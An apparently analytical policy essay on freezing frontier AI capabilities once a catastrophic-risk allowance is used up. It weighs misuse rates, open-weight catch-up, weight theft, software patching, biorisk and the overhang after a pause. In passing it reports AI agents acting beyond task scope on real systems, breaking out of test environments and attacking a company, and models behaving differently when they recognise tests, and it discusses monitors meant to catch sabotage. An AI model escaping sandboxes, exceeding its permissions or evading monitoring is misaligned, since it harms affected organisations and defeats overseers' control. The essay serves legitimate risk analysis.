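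Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can quickly become global, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh also answers the complaint that gradual harms are too complicated to track, proposing that regulators monitor warning signs and critical thresholds. But the paper doesn't set the thresholds or estimate a probability, so a regulator would have no figure to count against the allowance for this kind of risk, either once or every year.

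A sudden catastrophe is not always a step risk, however. If a terrorist used a ten-year-old model to spread a pathogen, the catastrophe would be sudden, but the chance of it would have recurred every year the model was available. Counting a risk against the allowance just once is defensible only for a sudden catastrophe that would happen, if at all, during training or soon afterwards, such as a new model taking control of its developer's computers while staff are still testing it. The body has to count the risk of misuse for every year a model is in service. It also has to count the risk from the gradual weakening of society every year, and revise the yearly rate as conditions change.

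Kasirzadeh recommends managing decisive risks through central control of advanced AI development, and accumulative risks through a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. A freeze is a form of central control, so financial regulators or election authorities would still have to deal with the harm that frozen models did in their fields.

### Waiting for an ordinary level of risk

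A body could also treat the exhausted allowance as an alarm and freeze AI capabilities until the risk rate returned to an ordinary background level. Past risk would no longer count against anyone. The risk budget in *CENTRY* works similarly for a single AI system, with estimates that change as new evidence arrives.

The length of the freeze would depend on what counts as an ordinary level of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, carry a risk of human extinction below one in 870,000 a year. Kent's standard for collider experiments was about 10^-15 a year. Britain's nuclear regulator calls a risk unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year, a far looser limit that applies to the death of one member of the public. The table shows how long a rate of 0.2% would take to fall to each level.

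| Background level, per year | Years if the rate falls 30% a year | Years if it halves every year | Time to add another 1% at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 4 | 100 years |
| 1 in 870,000 | 21 | 11 | 8,700 years |
| 10^-15 | 79 | 41 | 10 trillion years |

For human extinction, the natural rate is a reasonable target, because people already live with it and it would add very little risk over any period a government could plan for. The same target would be far too strict for the smaller catastrophes in California's law, which start at 50 deaths or serious injuries. Ordinary industrial accidents cause harm on that scale much more often than once in 870,000 years.

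Proposed limits on the rate of AI risk are far above these levels. AI Futures Project admits that its example limit, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month, is in one sense enormously high. For a single company, that is roughly 100,000 times the upper estimate for natural extinction. The group still thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to stay within the limit while AI was rapidly improving itself. A freeze would remove some of that difficulty, but it would not necessarily lower the rate. If the rate stayed at 0.2% a year, the freeze would never reach its target and would add 1% every five years.

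Waiting for the risk rate to fall to the background level gives the freeze a clear purpose and a condition for ending it. But total risk would still exceed the original limit, because risk keeps adding up until the rate has fallen. If the rate fell by 30% a year, the risk taken during the freeze would add about 0.67%, bringing the total to 1.67%. A body prepared to accept that total should set its allowance at 1.67% from the start and begin the freeze when developers have used 1 percentage point of it.

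## What makes models already in use more or less dangerous over time

In the ten-year example, a freeze added 0.65% of risk when the yearly rate fell by 30% a year, and 8% when it grew by 30%. Nobody has measured which way the rate would really go, but there is good evidence about what drives it. For deliberate misuse, the yearly rate is roughly

(people with a model who want to do harm) × (attempts each makes per year) × (chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe)

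A freeze keeps better models from raising an attack's chance of success, but that chance also depends on safeguards and defences. The number of would-be attackers and how often each one tries can still grow. If the number of would-be attackers doubles, safeguards and defences have to halve the chance of success to keep the rate of successful attacks level. Accidents work the same way, with running agents in place of people.

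### More users and more agents

In April 2026, Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), was that staff were running more autonomous agents than the usual access controls and monitoring could handle. A freeze would remove the part of that growth that comes from better models. But customers would keep finding new uses for existing models, and companies could run those models more widely on the chips they had reserved for larger training runs.

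Heavier use also makes rare behaviour more likely to appear. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a company that runs 100 tasks has a 1% chance of seeing it, and one that runs 10,000 has a 63% chance. In 2026, agents from more than one developer acted on real computer systems outside the scope of their tasks. Anthropic thinks cybersecurity tests are especially likely to produce such behaviour, partly because evaluators run them many thousands of times.

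### What people learn to do with a fixed model

Users need time to find out what a model can do. Mozilla used Anthropic's models to search the Firefox browser's code for security flaws, and its results got much better within a few months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both stronger models and better techniques for steering them, running them at scale and filtering out false alarms. A freeze would not stop people from refining these techniques, and attackers can learn them too.

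People discover some of a model's dangerous abilities only when they look for them. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* reports that eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, could detect the flaw Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Recognising a flaw that researchers have already described is easier than finding it in a large program, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, it suggests that people were overlooking some of what they could already do with models on their own computers.

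Attackers can also use security fixes, by studying the changed code to find the flaw and then attacking anyone who hasn't installed the update. This used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working exploits for eight of them without human help. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, it produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. With their safeguards turned off, Anthropic's publicly available models could also build exploits, though fewer.

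GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the group's researchers reported on 29 October 2026 that the model had turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. By then, anyone could download it. A tester who judged the model on its release day would probably have missed this ability.

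### How quickly the frozen level spreads

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, with varying results.

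| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that normally require ten years' experience. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven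 months older. The network had no defenders fighting back, so the test is weak evidence about well-protected targets. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI paid about $85 for one long run of the simulated attack with a closed model, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model.

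Epoch AI's four-month estimate is an average since January 2026. It corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI says is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some private testers run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models, even though it said GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at its release. It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The lag AISI measured has narrowed and the general lag Epoch AI measured has widened slightly, but they used different tests.

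If a freeze bound only the leading companies, open-weight developers moving at their present speed would reach the frozen level in four to seven months, or about eight if public tests understate the general gap by half. They might slow down as they approached it, which is why AI Futures Project allows about a year for China. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the especially large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, so the last stretch could take longer. Once they caught up, the developers outside the freeze would be the frontier, and the freeze would no longer limit what anyone could do.

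Anyone with enough chips could then misuse the model without supervision, whereas almost no one could before. An August 2025 data insight from Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Suppose the leading companies block 99% of harmful requests, and 2% of the people who want to do harm switch to an open model that blocks nothing. The share of harmful requests that succeed would triple, from 1% to about 3%.

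A freeze that binds every developer would avoid this only if it also banned the release of weights near the ceiling. Current rules don't go that far. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly leaves out open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, so the decision rests with developers. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks so that selected security partners could test it. Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities. It scored 84.5% on one test of that skill, higher than the best Anthropic and OpenAI models Z.ai compared it with, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI's broader measure put it six to seven months behind, so the single test probably overstated its overall ability.

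Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, Papadatos of SaferAI calls this claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

### Stolen weights

Even if no developer published the weights of a model at the frozen capability level, a thief could give others access to it by stealing them. The risk accumulates because the weights have to stay secret every year. If the chance of theft were 5% a year, the chance of at least one theft over ten years would be about 40%.

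A group has already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security. This is less serious than stealing the model's weights, because Anthropic can cut off the access. But each new partner creates another route to unauthorised access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and was adding about 150 more in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

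Anthropic considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to the model's weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most teams met the exit criteria for this work by early summer. A freeze would help such work, because security staff would protect the same few files for years instead of a more valuable one every few months. If the freeze binds only the leaders, a stolen copy is of little use after a year, because the same capability is free to download by then. Theft matters more if the freeze binds everyone and bans open weights, since it becomes the main way for the frozen level of capability to spread.

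### Repairing software

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain essential software, before anyone else could use a model that capable. Within a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla says in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders finally have a chance to win "decisively", after years in which the most they could hope for was to make attacks expensive.

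Mozilla has a full-time security team that controls its own code. Much of the internet runs on open-source software maintained by volunteers, where repairs are much slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects and publishes running totals.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

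The May figures for confirmed and fixed flaws come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). Between the two dates, models found about 28 possible flaws for every one that maintainers fixed. Reviewers confirmed 94% of those they checked, so most of the rest are probably real. People have to confirm and report each flaw, and by November Anthropic had reported only 5,087 to maintainers. A serious bug takes two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The count of fixes is somewhat too low because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, but a released fix protects only people who install it.

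Companies repair their own systems faster. Anthropic, for example, made 18,000 internal fixes, and Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Amodei calling that number representative of what AI is finding across the industry. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks in May.

A freeze could help defenders more than these figures suggest. A given model, used in a given way, can find only a limited number of flaws in a program. If its abilities stay fixed, maintainers can fix those flaws until attackers with the same model find few left. Without a freeze, each stronger model finds more. After Mythos had been scanning the world's software for months, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described how an unreleased successor found ways to take over Chrome after one click by the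 user, and Linux computers without any clicks. However, programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, and better techniques would help the frozen model find more, so it might never run out of flaws to find.

Removing exposed code also protects against flaws that nobody has found. Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessarily exposed code in 25 large open-source projects. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, responded by making about 20% of its code unreachable by users who have not logged in. If somebody broke the freeze and trained a stronger model, this kind of repair would hold up best.

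IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that defenders cannot keep pace because attackers have stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automating their work. It cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber skills are doubling every four months. A freeze would largely stop that growth, but attackers would keep their incentives, and defenders would still have to install each fix before someone used it to develop an attack. Anthropic plans to publish details of serious flaws after 30 days instead of the usual 90, starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That gives attackers less time to find the same flaw independently, but it also gives volunteers less time to repair it.

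### Safeguards on a model that stays the same

Developers can keep improving the safeguards around a frozen model. After incidents involving its agents in the summer, Anthropic built a classifier, a smaller program that screens each action, to catch agents trying to escape a test environment. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also offers a product that uses Mythos 5 to scan customers' own code. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes without getting the model itself. Arrangements like this let defenders benefit without increasing the number of people who could misuse the model.

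Safeguards work better the longer a model stays in use, because developers learn how people get around them and can close each gap. Some of this work starts again with every new model. But safeguards can also fail for a long time without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, and many of the vendors that vetted them had no screening that could have stopped a would-be weapon maker. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, which makes it hard to find out what people asked. A body keeping a risk allowance would have had to go back and raise its estimate of the risk during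 those eleven months.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed an adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability. At first, only a few well-funded companies can produce the ability, but costs then fall and many others gain it. Toner thinks that stopping the spread permanently would require very intrusive controls, and that societies should use the buffer to prepare. They could repair software, train police and hospital staff, or change how banks confirm a caller's identity.

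AISI likewise calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed models. Four to seven months was enough for Mozilla but is far too short for most others. When Anthropic launched its programme for defenders, it warned that protecting the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. Without a freeze, each stronger model also starts a new buffer before defenders have finished using the previous one.

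If a freeze binds only the leading developers, it prevents new buffers but doesn't lengthen the current one, because followers would still catch up in about a year or less. If it binds everyone and bans open weights near the ceiling, the buffer lasts until the freeze ends or somebody steals a copy of a model. Z.ai's two weeks is also a buffer, but a maintainer needs about that long to fix one serious bug.

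### Why biology is different

In cybersecurity, the defender can run the attacker's model on the same code, fix what it finds and send the fix to every computer at almost no cost. Protecting people from a disease is slower, because somebody has to develop a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and give it to people one at a time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says drugs usually take seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation. The first COVID-19 vaccines were exceptionally fast, taking about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval, but the disease spread worldwide in much less time.

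A freeze of two or three years could therefore be long enough to make software much safer, but probably not to make people much safer from a new pathogen. Some biological defences work against unknown pathogens, just as removing exposed code protects software from unknown flaws. They include cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks, sewage monitoring and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Governments could make progress on these during a freeze, but they are slow to build. Amodei expects AI to speed up medicine, and thinks faster drug approval may help with biodefence. Under a freeze, any help from AI would have to come from existing models.

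Current models' contribution to the danger is less clear in biology than in cybersecurity. The best evidence is a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, they assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Participants attempted real laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI.

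Those percentages represent four people and five people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, consistent with either no benefit or a substantial one. The trial also provides little evidence about people with scientific training.

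The trial tested models from mid-2025, and a freeze now would allow much more capable ones. Amodei thinks biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks that Mythos revealed. The null result is therefore weak evidence about the models a freeze would leave in use. But a freeze would make such trials more useful. The results were published more than half a year after the laboratory work, and by then companies had replaced the models. If the models stayed the same, researchers could run a larger trial, repeat it with people who had spent a year learning to use them, and publish results that still applied.

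A body that manages a risk allowance should estimate separately how fast cyber risk and biological risk are changing. Suppose that when a freeze begins, cyberattacks and biological attacks each make up half of a yearly risk of 0.2%. If repairs reduce the cyber risk by 30% a year while the biological risk grows by 30% a year as more people get access, the total stays at 0.2% in the second year and then climbs to about 1.1% by the tenth. Anyone who tracked only the total would miss the early growth in biological risk.

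## What builds up during a freeze and how it could end

While governments and software maintainers use a freeze to prepare, chip makers keep building chips and researchers keep finding cheaper ways to train models. Nobody is allowed to use that work to build a model above the ceiling until the freeze ends. Critics of a pause call the unused chips, methods and money an overhang, and worry that developers would then use all of it at once.

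### Why a sudden jump could be worse than steady progress

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this case in *AI pause will likely backfire*, during a 2023 debate on pausing. Her argument holds only if chips, methods or money keep growing during the pause, developers cannot use them, the pause ends quickly, and capability then rises faster than it would have without a pause.

Belrose based her estimate on hardware. The computation a dollar buys on graphics chips doubled every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021. If that continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years.

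She thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people want, comes from sudden jumps in capability. Developers learn to control a model by watching how it behaves, correcting it and watching again. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, they have time to do this and can use older, well-tested models to help check the new one. After a large jump, the new model might outsmart both its developers and the older models.

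Whether an overhang raises the total risk therefore depends on whether the speed of catching up affects risk. On Gan's accounting of step risk, catching up suddenly would add no more risk than catching up slowly. If Belrose is right, it could add much more. But Belrose also argues that returns to training compute diminish sharply. This is why she expects steady progress if there is no pause, and it also means that a large backlog of chips would yield a smaller jump in capability.

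### The size of the backlog

Companies also buy more chips each year, which Belrose's figure leaves out. Suppose the computing power available for one training run grows 2.5-fold a year, and training methods become 3 to 6 times as efficient each year, in line with past estimates. If nothing else restrains developers, two years of growth multiplies the effective compute they could use by

2.5² × 3² ≈ 56, or 2.5² × 6² = 225

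| Length of freeze | Computation per dollar, Belrose's rate | Chips at 2.5 times a year | Chips and methods, 3 times a year | Chips and methods, 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 2 years | 1.7 | 6.3 | 56 | 225 |
| 5 years | 4 | 98 | 24,000 | 760,000 |

The last row is hard to believe. Companies would have to buy about a hundred times as much computing power without being able to use it for a larger model, and methods would have to improve as fast as before although nobody could test them above the ceiling.

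The two-year figures are more plausible. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, effective compute grew about 320-fold if methods improved threefold a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a 56-fold jump would produce about 70% of the capability gain between those models, which took developers 28 months. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a company with 100,000 of these chips would need about two months for a training run of Grok 4's size. With 6.25 times the computing power, it could do a run 6.25 times as large in the same time. Post-training and testing would add some months. The resulting model would be no stronger than the one developers would have built without a freeze, but two years of progress would arrive within perhaps half a year.

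The backlog also depends on what the freeze holds fixed. If the ceiling limits training compute, developers can use each better method as soon as they find it, so only the 6.25-fold growth in chips is unused when the freeze ends. If the ceiling limits tested capability or log-perplexity, neither more chips nor better methods can take a model past it, and the full 56-fold to 225-fold backlog builds up. A freeze that holds capabilities back more effectively therefore allows a larger jump when it ends.

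AI Futures Project's modelling of Anthropic's delay gives a small-scale example of how much lost time developers can make up. Lifland reports that postponing pretraining by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but Anthropic would still make up more than nine-tenths of the lost time. That fraction probably doesn't apply to a freeze of several years, because researchers would go without the stronger models that speed up their work.

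### Whether other technologies jumped after a pause

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) concludes that there are none. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then a rapid return to the trend.

The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get those engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for two years, but it did not quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again. Heninger also found a pause and catch-up in fibre-optic cables, but that pause was technical, because the next generation of cables needed three design changes at once. In the comments on *Are there examples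 of overhang for other technologies*, the LessWrong copy of the review, he granted that the US Navy between the world wars might look somewhat similar, but the navies of the other great powers did not.

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Bans seldom end completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned experiments with recombinant DNA, and a conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the ban with strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still stricter than before the ban. A ban also discourages investors and drives talented people into other fields. And if AI companies buy fewer chips, chip makers have less reason to improve them.

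The reasons about money, talent and chips apply well to a ban on AI but much less to a freeze. Companies would still sell their existing models, so they would keep earning money, hiring engineers and buying chips to serve customers. They could switch many of those chips to training the day the freeze ended. Heninger's search is also weak evidence about bans that end completely, because he found so few. AI Impacts still considers an overhang plausible and bad, but thinks progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace, if the ban ended at all.

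### Limiting chips and raising the ceiling in steps

A government could reduce the backlog by limiting chips as well as training. In the example above, if the supply of chips were held constant, only better methods would add to the backlog, so after two years it would be between 9 and 36 instead of between 56 and 225. Belrose objected in 2023 that most proposals for a pause ignored hardware, and that limiting hardware research is politically much harder because gamers and scientists use the same chips.

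Two later proposals do limit hardware. *Press Play To Continue*, by the AI policy writer Leicht, describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt the building of data centres. Leicht thinks people campaigning for such measures misjudge the politics even if they are right about the risks. Scher and colleagues would track chips, limit research and check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. They considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this so that people could keep using existing models.

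Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that the full economic benefits of present models depend on more data centres. If a government limits chips and stops building data centres, it gives up part of the benefit that makes a freeze more attractive than a full stop.

The authority could also release the backlog slowly. Suppose that after a two-year freeze it raises the ceiling so that developers make up the missed progress over n years. During that time they would advance

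(n + 2) / n

times as fast as they would have done without a freeze. If they caught up in one year, progress would be three times as fast as normal. Over three years it would be about 1.7 times as fast, and over ten years 1.2 times. Belrose is therefore right that a gradual release still means faster progress than normal. But the authority can make the difference small if it stays in control long enough, or remove it entirely by raising the ceiling at the normal rate and leaving developers two years behind for good.

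She doubts that governments would manage this. She expects the decision to end a pause to become a culture war with little connection to safety research, and she expects countries outside the agreement to force an early end as they catch up. Heninger expects governments to keep restrictions for too long, because the coalition that won the ban would still exist when the ban was due to expire, and the industry would have less money to fight it. The outcome probably depends on who has joined. A freeze is more likely to end in a rush if only a few countries take part, and more likely to outlast its purpose if it binds every serious competitor.

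In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position. He prefers to vary the speed of development, which he compares to flattening a curve. A slowdown leaves a smaller backlog than a freeze because developers use some of the new chips and methods as they arrive. But it also adds step risk from the beginning, which a body with no allowance left cannot accept.

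### Safety research on frozen models

The time gained from a freeze is valuable if researchers use it to make later models safer. At the productivity Gan assumes for safety research, two years of work would remove seven-eighths of all later risk. To cancel that gain, the jump at the end of the freeze would have to make later development eight times as dangerous. If the research were a tenth as productive, two years would remove only about 18% of later risk, and a jump that made development 22% more dangerous would cancel it.

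Belrose expects little from such research. She considers safety work and capability work almost inseparable and thinks researchers need new models to test their ideas. As evidence, she cites the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study and relied on theory. She says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leader in that work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. She expects a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

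That comparison doesn't fit a freeze in 2026 very well. Researchers before 2020 had almost nothing to experiment on, but researchers during a freeze would have today's models, some of which have broken out of test environments and attacked real companies. Belrose also wrote that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned than it already was, which nobody could reasonably say about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. According to the Indian Express, he has several plans for the extra time, including more careful operations, better testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

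Much of this work doesn't need a stronger model. Engineers can repair sandboxes, and researchers can look for hidden goals in a model that already recognises when people are testing it. They could also study one model for several years instead of starting again with each release. But they could not observe problems that appear only in stronger models. In his OpenAI post, Pachocki expects the usual alignment audits to become even less reliable at the next level of capability. A method that works on every frozen model might fail on the first model trained after the freeze.

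Frozen models could also do some of the safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would shorten a halt by much, because the first AI systems able to do such research may not solve the problem quickly, and people could not be confident that the systems were trying to help. More capable systems would do better but would be more dangerous to build. Pachocki expects AI to contribute a lot to alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to keep up with the progress AI could bring to pretraining. A freeze would help by holding pretraining at the ceiling while safety research advanced.

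Estimates of the time needed differ greatly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a large difference. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and doesn't believe people are only a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligent AI with high confidence. Scher and colleagues say five years might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough.

A freeze also doesn't ensure that companies do any safety research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 4% for other research, including safety. Under their proposed rule, capability research falls to 19% and other research rises to 11%, while the rest goes mostly to customers. Such a rule would suit a freeze because it would provide computing power for safety work and slow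 the growth of the overhang by leaving companies less computing power for finding better training methods. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would, on its own, delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in capability driven by AI that improves AI) by about a year. They expect that to be too little and want governments to spend the year setting up something more durable.

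### What could justify ending the freeze

Safety research and waiting don't restore an exhausted allowance, so the body has no allowance left for a model above the ceiling unless it kept a reserve. It could adopt a new allowance, lower its estimate of the risk already taken, or require proof that the next model adds almost no risk.

A new allowance is the simplest option and the easiest to abuse. If the body accepts another 1%, it should say that its total limit is now about 2% and explain why it changed its mind. One legitimate reason is that continuing the freeze has become more dangerous than resuming training. Suppose the frozen models carry a risk of 0.2% a year, which adds up to 3.9% over twenty years. If training a new generation of models carried a one-time risk of 1% but cut the yearly risk to 0.05%, perhaps because the new models were much better at stopping attacks, the twenty-year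 total would be about 2%. Companies that want to resume will claim that their next model would make the world safer, so people with no stake in the outcome should estimate the risks, as Kent proposed for collider experiments.

The body could revise its estimate of past risk only if analysts learned something about the models. Suppose half of a 1% total came from the chance that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and a large trial then showed that the model helped little. Analysts might reduce that part from 0.5% to 0.1%, freeing 0.4 percentage points of the allowance. But two years of a freeze at 0.2 percentage points a year would use up the same amount. New evidence can also raise the estimate, as it would have when Anthropic's missing biological filters came to light, and the body would have to accept those revisions too.

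The absence of a catastrophe is not enough to justify ending a freeze, because it may barely lower the estimate of past risk. Suppose analysts think it equally likely that past development carried a 1% or a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, for an average estimate of 0.55%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe was 99% in the first case and 99.9% in the second, so its absence should lower their average only to about 0.548%.

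Proving that the next model adds almost no risk requires defining "almost". If the body had kept a 0.1% risk in reserve, it could permit a hundred models that each added one chance in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, testers need about 300,000 independent attempts without a failure. Even those tests would measure the risk per attempt, not the risk over years of use by millions of people, and they would prove little about a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

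*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of causing serious harm is safe. Westover expects auditors to make unprincipled judgments under great pressure to let development continue, so companies would take the same risks as before but with official approval. That is a strong objection to relying on such cases now, though safety research during a freeze might eventually answer it. A small increase in the ceiling would also be easier to judge than a 56-fold jump in effective compute, which is another reason for the body to raise the ceiling in steps.

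### Conditions proposed in November 2026

Neither developers nor their critics have proposed conditions for ending a freeze that begins when a risk allowance runs out. But several proposals set conditions for going beyond a limit, and those conditions could also apply to ending a freeze.

| Proposal | Condition for going further | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, November 2026 | A concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning | Misuse by people, and whether the new method works on stronger models |
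| OpenAI's statement, November 2026 | Enough ability to monitor models at the first threshold, and sufficient safeguards at later ones | The thresholds and the standard of proof |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Safety and security improvements that match the new capabilities | How to decide that they match |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement on methods, controls on misuse and spread, and a globally monitored project | How long this would take |

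Pachocki's milestone is the most concrete of these, and researchers could start work on it with frozen models. They might train some models to sabotage a task, then measure how often a new monitoring method caught them without seeing their written reasoning. A method that worked would reduce the chance that a stronger model could act against its developer undetected. It would do much less to stop a criminal who stole the weights and switched the monitoring off. A body using his condition would need a separate condition for misuse, and would still have to decide how much of its risk allowance the next model could use.

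Scher and colleagues come closer to covering the whole risk. They say world leaders may also want to solve or reduce problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the restrictions. But each additional condition makes the freeze less likely to end. The other proposals have fewer conditions because they leave out parts of the risk.

AI Futures Project would also resume development for a reason unrelated to safety. According to Lifland, the group wants an immediate pause in AI research to buy time for negotiations with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. That may be the best choice in a bad situation, but a rival's decision would have overridden the risk allowance.

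### If nobody meets the conditions

OpenAI accepts in principle that development might never pass a certain point. In a statement, it says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and it wants every frontier developer to make the same commitment. It also says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. This exception makes it hard to rely on a company's promise to wait forever.

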